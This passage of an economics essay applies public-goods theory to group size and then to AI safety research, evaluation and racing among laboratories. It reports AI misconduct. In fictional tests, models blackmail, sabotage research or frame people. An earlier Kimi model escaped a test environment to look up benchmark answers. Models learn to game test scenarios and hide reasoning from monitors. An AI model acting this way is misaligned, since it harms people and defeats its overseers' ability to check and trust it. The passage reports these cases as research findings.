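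The results also do not contradict Olson's claim about the shortfall, if one measures it in money. With a return of 0.04, a full group of 100 gave about €27 of a possible €120 in an average round, while a group of 60 gave about €15 of a possible €72. The larger group gave a higher percentage of the best amount but fell short of it by €93, compared with €57 for the smaller group.

### Zero at every size

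None of these experiments directly tests Chamberlin's prediction that total provision of a normal good rises as a group grows. Their payoffs are linear, meaning that each token is worth the same as the one before, so the theory predicts that a self-interested person will give nothing whether the group has four members or a hundred.

To test Chamberlin's income effect, experimenters would have to pay people as in the running example, where each additional unit of either good is worth less than the last. They could then see whether total provision rises from 5 with one person towards 10 with a hundred people.

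In the linear experiments, all giving comes from motives that Chamberlin's model leaves out. Li and Noussair (2025), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, describe conditional cooperation, the tendency to cooperate if and only if others do, as the most common behaviour in social dilemmas. Conditional cooperators give more when others give more, whereas the members in Chamberlin's model give less. If most conditional cooperators also give slightly less than the average they have just seen, the average falls every round, much as it does in the experiments.

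Experiments with linear payoffs can still provide evidence against Olson, since he expected real people to withhold contributions in large groups. But they provide little evidence about the mechanism Chamberlin and McGuire proposed.

These experiments also reveal little about organising, because in most of them members could only decide individually whether to give. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) studied groups that could set up an institution to change the rules, for example by punishing people who did not contribute or enforcing a commitment to cooperate. Earlier experiments had found that this opportunity helps small groups. When Detemple and Kosfeld increased the group from four members to eight or twelve, institutions almost never formed. So although a hundred people acting separately may give as freely as eight, twelve may already be too many to agree on rules that would make everyone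 give. This supports Olson's argument about the cost of organising.

### Paying for cleaner air

Contributions in a token experiment benefit only the participants. In *CO2 Emission Reduction*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues replaced the common account with a real public good. They spent the contributions on permits from the European Union's emissions market and withdrew the permits so that nobody could use them to emit carbon dioxide. A more stable climate is nonrival, and practically all of its beneficiaries are outside the laboratory.

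In groups of up to 60, giving did not show its usual decline. During the first rounds, people took account of what the others in the laboratory gave, and then they kept their contributions steady. Weimann and colleagues suggest that participants had in mind a much larger group that included everyone outside the laboratory. If so, changing the number of people in the room does not necessarily change the size of the group that matters to the participants.

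They also describe an experiment by Goeschl and others (2020), in which the same people played the token game and decided separately whether to buy emission permits. Students spent about 30% of the money they were given on permits, and people from outside the university spent about half. How much people gave in the token game was only weakly related to how much they spent on permits. The difference between the two tasks may explain part of this, but the weak relationship is a reason for caution about applying results from one to the other.

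### The blocking of Chinese Wikipedia

An online encyclopaedia is close to a pure public good. When the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia for about a year, the Chinese-language edition suddenly lost many of its readers and contributors, but people elsewhere could still read and edit it. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, used the block as a natural experiment, since it changed the size of the group for reasons outside the contributors' control.

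After the other contributors were blocked, those who remained reduced their own contributions by 42.8% on average. On Chamberlin's account, they should have written more, to make up for part of the loss. If, for illustration, the blocked contributors had been doing half the work, total provision would have fallen by 71%, compared with 50% if the remaining contributors had written as much as before.

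Zhang and Zhu explained this by the social benefits of contributing, such as company and recognition, which grow with the size of the group and the amount one contributes. *Dividing the Chinese Wikipedia*, a short commentary on the paper, mentions two findings that support this explanation. The decline was associated with having a personal or discussion page on the site, and with having collaborators whom the government had blocked. To check whether the decline was seasonal, Zhang and Zhu also examined the same weeks of 2003 and 2004.

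The social explanation is plausible, but the block took away readers as well as contributors, so a volunteer who cared only about how many people her articles would help also had less reason to write. Contributors also build on one another's work, so the result is not just the sum of their separate contributions. One person starts an article, another corrects it and a third translates the sources. With fewer collaborators, an hour's work may have produced less. All three explanations imply that an additional member of such a group encourages the others to contribute, which is the opposite of what Olson expected and more than Chamberlin predicted.

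The study measures what happened when a large group suddenly shrank, but a group that grows slowly may behave differently. The number of edits is also an imperfect measure of provision, since one good article can be worth more than many small changes.

### Forests

Firewood is rival, unlike an encyclopaedia article. In *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action* (2004), Amy Poteete and Elinor Ostrom drew on field studies of groups that share forests and found that group size had no uniform effect. For at least some kinds of collective action, the relationship was not linear, so neither the smallest nor the largest groups necessarily did best.

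This can happen even when the resource is fully rival. Suppose a forest yields firewood worth $3,000 a year if someone guards it, a guard costs $600, and no household can spare more than $20 in cash.

| Households | Firewood for each | Most they can raise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $300 | $200 |
| 30 | $100 | $600 |
| 100 | $30 | $2,000 |

A larger village can split the cost of a guard among more households, but it must also divide the wood among them. A village of ten has the most to gain per household but cannot afford the guard. A village of a hundred can easily afford him, but each household gets so little wood that it may not bother to pay. A village of about thirty can just raise the money, and each household still has a good deal at stake.

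Poteete and Ostrom also warned that a group's size may be a result of its success as much as a cause. People may join a group because its forest is in good condition, or leave one that has failed. A survey that finds large groups with healthy forests therefore doesn't show that adding members would improve a forest. The Wikipedia study is less exposed to this problem, because the government changed the group's size for reasons unrelated to how well the group was working.

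### Riots and campus protests

Oliver and Marwell opened their paper with evidence from riots, protests and social movements. Spilerman (1970) found that the size of a city's Black population predicted where the American riots of the 1960s would occur, and that nothing else appeared to matter. Scott and El-Assal (1969) found that the number of students was the only significant predictor of demonstrations and other disturbances at universities. Oliver and Marwell added that Black Americans and women have produced much larger movements in the United States than Armenian Americans or paraplegics have.

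In 1970, Marwell had suggested a reason for the campus result. Suppose that 1% of students anywhere are ready to demonstrate and that a demonstration needs at least 50 people. A college of 2,000 has 20 such students, while a university of 20,000 has 200. Demonstrations will therefore occur at the university but not at the college, even though their students are equally willing.

This is good evidence against the claim that large groups do nothing at all, but much weaker evidence about how group size affects the individual member. If only 0.5% of the university's students were willing to demonstrate, half the proportion at the college, that would still be 100 students, and the demonstration would take place. The larger group would have the higher count of events even though each of its members was less likely to act.

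Large populations also have more opportunities for a riot or other event to occur. If each of ten towns has a 10% chance of a riot in a given year, the chance of at least one riot among them is 65%. A city with the same total population could have a 65% chance of a riot even if its residents were no more inclined to riot than the towns' residents.

The number of participants is an even less reliable guide to provision, because it measures what people contributed rather than what they obtained. Two hundred demonstrators at the university may fail to change a policy that twenty could have changed at the college, if the university's administration is used to protests or responds only when a certain proportion of students takes part. Some rioters may not have been trying to provide a collective good. To compare provision, one would need to know what each group wanted, how much of it the group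 obtained, and how much would have been best for its members.

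## Is AI safety research a nonrival good?

Research differs from firewood or a demonstrator's afternoon because it produces knowledge. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). An idea, such as the design of a machine, is nonrival because any number of factories can use it at once. It is also partly excludable because its inventor can keep it secret or patent it. Romer contrasted ideas with skills, which are rival because a skilled person can't work in two places at the same time.

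AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or conduct their developers never intended. Suppose that it costs a laboratory $10 million to find a new safety method and another $1 million to apply it to a model. Publication then makes a large difference to what a group of laboratories spends:

| Laboratories using the method | Total if each finds it alone | Total if the first one publishes | Average with publication |
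|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11m | $11m | $11m |
| 5 | $55m | $15m | $3m |
| 20 | $220m | $30m | $1.5m |

The average falls towards $1 million but never below it, since publication spreads only the cost of discovery.

In *Is Science a Public Good?* (1994), the French sociologist Michel Callon stressed the costs of using knowledge. He argued that a scientific statement is useless without skills and equipment, which are scarce, so science is not a public good by nature. This shows that free knowledge can be expensive to use, but that is different from being rival. If a second laboratory spends $1 million on applying a method, the first can still use it as well as before. The two hinder each other only if they compete for the same engineers or computer chips. Callon's objection is about the skills and equipment, which matter more than the knowledge itself in some parts of safety research.

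### AI safety described as a public good

Some writers have called AI safety as a whole a public good. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* used the label to present a meeting of Chinese and Western AI scientists in Venice. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller argument. Companies and countries may free ride on one another's safety measures. A great power might still pay for some safety alone, as in Olson's privileged groups, though powers acting without coordination could drive one another into a race.

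The label "public good" fits AI safety when safety means that no AI system causes a catastrophe. Everyone benefits from that, and one country's safety doesn't reduce another's. Blomquist and colleagues give a low risk of world war as a similar example. But research is only a means to safety and need not share its properties. Blomquist and colleagues write that the label would imply that safety knowledge and practices should be open to all, which treats a description as a demand. In fact, a laboratory can easily withhold a finding by not publishing it.

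Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety a shared responsibility must not let the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems escape their own. They also warn that safety requirements could hold back development in poorer countries. Both are good reasons to be careful with the label in politics, but neither affects whether the research is rival. Determining that requires examining the parts of the research separately.

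| Part of safety research | Rival? | Excludable? | What another user costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published finding | no | no | the effort of understanding it |
| Secret finding | no | yes | the same, if the laboratory shares it |
| Evaluation software | no | only before release | computing power for each run |
| Secret test questions | partly | yes | a higher risk of a leak |
| Method applied to one model | not among that model's users | depends on who may use the model | new data and training for any other model |
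| Staff time and computing power | yes | yes | whatever else they would have done |

### What a published finding saves

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of a published finding. It describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reduced a fault it had earlier found in models across the industry. In fictional tests, a model with a strong goal gets a chance to pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the chance in 22% of cases.

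The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these to about 1%. They then tried conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These worked equally well with 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

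The researchers also published their method for generating the advice conversations. Claude drafts a user's question, improves it, answers it, and then rewrites the answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The researchers tested which steps mattered by leaving some out. The rate was 19% when they skipped rewriting the answer and 2% when they skipped improving the question, which is close enough to the full method's rate that the difference could be chance.

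Another laboratory that reads this can copy the success and avoid repeating the failures. It learns, for example, that good examples alone do little, without making that information less useful to Anthropic. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar failure at Google DeepMind, where removing the examples that show an unwanted behaviour often failed to remove the behaviour.

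Even enemies can share knowledge of this sort. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Sharing them did not make American locks less effective, and the United States also wanted Soviet weapons locked.

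### Tests that wear out

Safety researchers also share tools. Britain's AI Safety Institute developed Inspect, a software framework for testing models. According to Bucknall and colleagues, an international network of such institutes used Inspect in a joint trial, together with a Singaporean tool named Project Moonshot. Petri, another shared tool, audits a model's behaviour over multi-turn conversations. This software is nonrival, like Oliver and Marwell's compiler, though each user must pay for the computing power to run it. Wider use may make the tools more valuable, since results from the same software are easier to compare.

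The questions in a test, by contrast, can become less informative once models have been exposed to them or developers have trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that the models could not know about it. A later model may have been trained on text about the test and behave well only because it recognises it. When the researchers trained Claude on scenarios like those in the test, its score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not, so the score became a less reliable guide to how the model would behave elsewhere.

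An evaluator can protect a test by keeping the questions secret, but each additional holder makes a leak more likely. If each holder has a 2% chance per year of leaking them into some model's training data, the chance that they stay secret for the year is 90% when five organisations hold them and 36% when fifty do. Secret questions are therefore partly rival, even though they can be copied for free.

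### Applying a method to one model

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot has measured what one safety precaution cost its own model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning that anybody can download the numerical parameters that make it work. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before releasing it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

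| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competing open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal lowered performance by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the improvement since K3. It was meant to weaken the model's hacking ability, but it also makes the model less useful to customers who want it to look for flaws in their own software.

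Moonshot and its customers bear that loss, while the benefit goes to people whom the model's users might otherwise have attacked. The size of the benefit depends on other developers. An attacker can download DeepSeek's model instead, so the removal lowers the higher of the two models' scores on this test from 90.5% to 85.7%. That drop is about half of what Moonshot gave up.

DeepSeek could copy the idea of removing dangerous material from training data for free, but it would have to filter its own data and train its own model. Moonshot's work on Kimi doesn't help DeepSeek's users, but it helps all of Kimi's users equally, however many there are, because every copy of the model comes from the same training on filtered data.

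Developers may not always have to remove a skill for every user. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a study described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, confines knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses to separate modules that the developer can switch on or off. A company that keeps its model on its own computers could leave a hacking module on for trusted customers. This would help less with a model like Kimi, whose users could switch the module on themselves if the release included it.

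### How far findings transfer between models

The savings from publication depend on whether a method that works on one model also works on another. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This evidence concerns one model in new situations, so it does not show that a method fails when another laboratory tries it on another model. If a method has the same weakness on every model, a warning about that weakness applies to other laboratories' models too.

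Direct evidence on other models is more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, looked for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one used to develop them. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of *Teaching Claude Why* says that Anthropic tried a related method on other companies' open models, Llama and Qwen, and released the results. Those experiments taught the models toy values, so they are weaker evidence about serious faults.

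General theories should apply more widely than particular remedies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning (training by reward) make a trait more common in a model. Its authors, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the framework on more than one training set-up. Researchers at competing companies would have little reason to write such a paper together if different principles governed each company's models.

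A fault's cause can still be specific to one model. Engels and Nanda examined three traits that a partly trained version of Google's Gemini had and other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in Anthropic's scenario. They traced the last two largely to the "teacher", the model that had written the example answers for Gemini's training. Using a different teacher's answers for a small set of prompts removed the behaviour, but dropping those prompts did not. Another laboratory can use the same method, but it will probably have used a different teacher, so it must trace its own model's faults.

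A finding that transfers poorly costs more for each additional user to adopt, but it is still nonrival. In the opening example, if every later laboratory had to repeat half of the $10 million discovery, twenty laboratories would spend $125 million, or $6.25 million each. They would spend $1.5 million each if the method transferred fully and $11 million each without sharing.

Findings also go out of date. Many safety checks rely on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Such checks will lose value however many laboratories use them, so the loss comes from obsolescence rather than crowding. OpenAI's finding is also an example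 of nonrival use, since it helped Anthropic's team decide what to work on.

### Evaluators and computing power

Staff time is rival. METR is a nonprofit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access much like an employee's. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace. They can't examine another company during the hours they spend at Anthropic. If six companies wanted the same service and METR could find nobody else to send, each would get one person.

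METR cannot easily solve this by hiring. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models go wrong, and who own no shares in the company they evaluate. Few people have that expertise, and AI companies want to hire them too. An expert who joins a company can no longer evaluate it independently.

Evaluators can save some labour by using one method for several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise on the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR had to devise its questions only once, but somebody still had to review each company's evidence.

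Access is excludable, since the company decides whom to let in. It is much less rival than the evaluators' time, because a second evaluator can read the same internal document without using it up, although both will need answers from the same busy staff.

AI systems may relieve the shortage of researchers. Chen and colleagues built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8. Each searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and tried to improve the model's safety scores without much loss of general ability. The best of their methods beat those that 28 experienced human researchers had devised in up to eight hours. Starting from the human researchers' ideas did not improve the AI systems' results.

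Romer could treat skill as rival because it resided in a person. A skill that resides in software can run in many copies at once, limited by computing power. One chip can complete 48 half-hour training runs in a day, and each run takes time that could have gone to another. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks can measure, and contrasted them with problems that have no such score, where people have to judge the work and may get it wrong. Human judgement will probably remain scarce for longer in those parts of the field.

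### Secrecy

Keeping a finding secret makes it excludable but not rival. A commercial secret is usually worth keeping only because others could use it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Those developers could use the information without preventing Anthropic from using it, but Anthropic would lose its lead. A lead is rival, like the sales of Olson's competing firms, because one company can be further ahead only if another is further behind.

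Outsiders can't count findings that safety research laboratories never announce, so it is hard to tell how much the laboratories withhold. They do publish a substantial amount. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists 51 posts from the company's alignment team, 38 from the red team, which attacks the company's models to find their weaknesses, and 35 from the interpretability team. But these counts don't show whether Anthropic publishes nearly all of its findings or only a tenth.

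Outside reviews give a partial view of the rest. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic let METR read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and withheld five passages from the public version. In its exercise with four companies that spring, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. The redactions in November were much heavier. That alone does not show that secrecy is increasing, because the speed of a company's research is more useful to its competitors than most facts about its models' misconduct. All three reviews also concern risk assessments, and laboratories may be more open about methods, as Anthropic was with its recipe for training Claude.

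Anthropic says it withholds some information relevant to safety because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive. When a laboratory hides a safety method to protect its business, others must rediscover what they could have learned by reading about it. A procedure for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is just as easy to learn, but some of the people who would learn it are dangerous.

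The risk of sharing therefore doesn't depend on whether a good is rival. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which hostile states might cooperate on AI safety. They judged cooperation easier on verification (ways to check claims about an AI system) and common protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly consist of what all parties already know, while evaluations can expose national secrets. Evaluation software is as nonrival as a protocol, but a government may have good reason to be more careful about sharing what it learns from running the software.

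Publication can't be undone, but until a laboratory publishes a finding, it can limit access to a few partners. The finding is then more like a club good in Buchanan's sense than a collective good in Olson's. Outside evaluators offer a compromise, since they can see the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. The public then learns something about the risk, but other laboratories still lack the method for reducing it in their own models.

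### Research that also improves the product

Some safety research is worth its cost to the laboratory that does it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and improves both its performance and its safety. The laboratory gets a better product for itself, while others share in the safety. Economists call this combination of private and shared benefits a joint product.

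The extra sales that make safety research worth funding can also give a laboratory a reason to keep the results secret. Suppose a project costs $10 million, reduces the laboratory's own risk by an amount worth $3 million to it, and brings in $8 million from extra sales. The laboratory will go ahead, though it would not do so for safety alone. If publishing the research would let competitors copy the improvement and cut the extra sales to $4 million, the laboratory will do the research and keep it secret. If a law required publication, the laboratory would drop the project, because it would be spending $10 million to gain $7 million.

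Blomquist and colleagues see a similar tension between states. They want countries to share advances in safety, but some of these advances also make AI systems more capable, and governments want to limit the spread of capabilities with military uses. A leading state may refuse to share a safety method that would help a rival catch up, even if the method would make the rival's systems less dangerous.

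Private benefits also affect which research gets done. A company has an obvious commercial interest in an assistant that does not blackmail its customers. It has less interest in making its model worse at something customers will pay for, so free riding is a greater threat to precautions like Moonshot's. Moonshot took the precaution anyway. Its previous model had drawn scrutiny in August after escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, so the company may have hoped that an improved reputation would partly make up for the lost performance.

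## Does a larger number of AI developers mean more safety work?

The answer depends on whether the group whose interests count is the laboratories that build the most advanced systems, the states that host them, or everyone a catastrophe would harm. It also depends on what one measures. A new developer may add to total safety research and still lower the average per developer, widen the gap between the research done and the amount that would be best for the group, or make released systems more dangerous. Chamberlin and McGuire did not have AI development in mind, so applying their results to it is an inference.

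### New money, the same engineers

Their model fits published safety findings best because the findings are nonrival. Suppose a laboratory with 100 units of computing power would spend 6 on safety research if it were the only one. If more laboratories appear, either each brings 100 units of its own or they all divide the original 100.

| Laboratories | Total safety research if each brings 100 | Total if they divide 100 |
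|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 6.34 | 0.63 |

Total safety work rises very little when new laboratories bring their own resources, and most of it is lost when the existing resources are divided among more laboratories. The shortfall grows in both columns, but much more when newcomers bring their own resources, because the best total for ten such laboratories is 60 units.

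Much of the AI industry's money fits the first column because it is new. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, and its competitors would probably not have received all of that money if Anthropic did not exist. Skilled people are closer to the second column. When safety researchers leave one laboratory to found another, the industry has no more of them than before, and training new ones takes years.

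Economists who model the industry have made different assumptions about whether new laboratories add resources. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that each new laboratory brings its own computing power. Gan contrasts this with a model by Bueno de Mesquita and others in which the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and splitting the pool among more companies shifts resources towards speed.

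Figures on actual safety spending are scarce. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the company's own estimate for 13–20 July. One company's figure for one week cannot show a trend, but it can be compared with the model. If five identical laboratories each devoted 6% of their research compute to safety and cared only about the shared knowledge, the formula implies that any of them alone would devote 24%. A company seems unlikely to devote that much merely because it had no rivals, so some of the 6% probably brings Anthropic private benefits.

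### What one large company gains

A very large developer may also gain enough from shared safety to pay for some of it alone, as in Olson's privileged groups. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe would wipe it out. Research that lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1 billion to the company, whatever anyone else does. If ten companies divided the same business equally, each would pay at most $100 million for that research. A new developer therefore weakens the first company's incentive to fund safety if it takes that company's customers, but not if it creates a new market.

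Even the trillion-dollar company would do far too little safety work from everyone else's point of view. If eight billion people would each pay $10 for the same reduction in risk, it is worth another $80 billion to them. The company would still turn down a $5 billion project that achieved it, because the project would cost more than the company itself would gain.

A developer that does safety work for private reasons can also make its competitors more interested in that work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

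A reputation for being the most responsible company is rival, since only one can hold it, but here the rivalry favours safety. Once a competitor copies a safety practice, the first company has to do something more to stand out. More laboratories competing for the same recruits might strengthen this effect. However, it works only for practices that outsiders can see and value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to get the job. He also objects that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence along with the race to the top. Amodei grants that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field.

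### Racing to the precipice

Some precautions slow a developer down, which can make it fall behind in the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

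A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *δ*, its chance of winning rises by *δ*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now less safe by *δ*. Gain and loss balance when

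*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

and teams choose complete safety if this exceeds 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety of 1/2 and ten choose 1/10, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 90%. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win and so less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, but cutting a corner still improves its chances by as much as before.

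Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for better-informed teams. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 4 and *e* is 0.5:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 10 | 20% | 34% | 44% |

If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows, and that lead is usually smaller when there are more teams. The middle column contains an exception, because a team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. With ten teams, competition is so fierce that even strong teams cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most helpful way to change the number of teams would usually be to encourage them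 to merge.

The model leaves out research that one team does and all can use. If such research, once published, halved the slowdown from a given precaution, *μ* would in effect double. By the formula above, that would offset a doubling in the number of teams.

### Who bears the risk

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the race model assumes a disaster affects all developers equally. Under that assumption, avoiding disaster is nonrival, and each developer neglects the benefit to the others. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that the risk falls only on the developer who ignores safety. This gives each developer a private reason to be careful, though ignoring safety still lets it move faster and saves the cost of precautions.

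That private reason may not be enough. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option even when it carried the highest private risk in the experiment. Those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. The participants raced in pairs, so any conclusion about larger races is an inference, but in a race among ten developers, nine would be behind the leader.

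In Gan's more detailed model, laboratories decide how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable while AI goes from automating engineering to surpassing human scientists. Working faster improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at one laboratory destroys the value of all of them.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
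|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. Gan also assumed that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories. When Gan instead gave each laboratory a fixed hazard, research shares could fall as others joined, but overall risk still rose across the cases calculated, which ranged from one laboratory to five.

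Every laboratory in the table spends 5% of its computing power on safety, and its findings do not help the others. Gan's results therefore leave out the main benefit a newcomer could bring, which is safety research that other laboratories can use. They do show that racing would offset part of this benefit. If safety research became a quarter more productive everywhere, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed. But racing laboratories would speed up in response, so it would fall only to 66%.

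### Is a slowdown an exclusive good?

Laboratories that slow down together resemble Olson's firms that hold back output to keep prices up. An outsider can take the lead they give up, just as it can take the sales a cartel gives up. Gan's formulas can be used to test this comparison. In the next table, a laboratory that holds back adopts the pace of the common rule, while the others do what is best for themselves. An all-out race is worth 100 to each laboratory. The payoffs are rounded calculations from the model, not Gan's published results.

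| Laboratories that hold back | Value to each that holds back | Value to each that does not | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 100 | 75% |
| 1 | 80 | 210 | 57% |
| 2 | 180 | 570 | 17% |
| 3 | 330 | | 6% |

An AI laboratory gains by not slowing down for safety, whatever the others do. This makes the situation a Prisoner's Dilemma, a comparison Axios makes in the headline of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A laboratory gains most when it is the only one that doesn't slow down, as a firm does when it alone stays out of a cartel.

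The laboratories differ from the firms when two of them slow down without the third. In the earlier example of four firms, three lost by colluding without the fourth. Here the two get 180 instead of 100. The outsider will probably win the prize, but it cannot take the lower risk away from them, because that benefit is nonrival. In Hardin's terms, *k* is 2. A partial slowdown can therefore benefit even the laboratories that make it. The gain depends on the danger, though. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the two would gain only a few per cent.

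Short delays also harm a laboratory much less than the table suggests. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. In Gan's calibration, arriving six weeks late lowers a laboratory's chance of winning the prize only from 33% to about 31%. Longer delays are harder for a laboratory to make alone. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's stock-market filing, the company will not pace its development by itself and expects to lose to rivals unless AI helps build later AI systems.

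### Asking for a rule

In July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for a slowdown itself. A reliable way to check whether a laboratory has complied with an agreement would be largely nonrival, since using it on one agreement would not make it less useful for the next.

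Anthropic committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thought limits on the speed of progress needed coordination across the industry. Some forms of that coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, because it generally treats agreements among rivals to hold back as harmful to customers. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. He argued that only law can ensure everyone complies.

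David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has raised two objections. According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), he asked in September why companies need Washington's permission to slow down. They don't need it for a six-week delay, but the table shows why a laboratory might sincerely want a rule for a long delay and still refuse to slow down first.

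His second objection, which VandeHei and Allen quote, is that Amodei's plan amounts to "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape the rules to shut out small ones. Compliance costs are largely fixed. A $20 million bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but it would ruin a start-up that takes in $10 million. Olson's theory partly supports this charge, since members of an exclusive group want outsiders either to join the agreement or to leave the market, and a costly law can bring about both.

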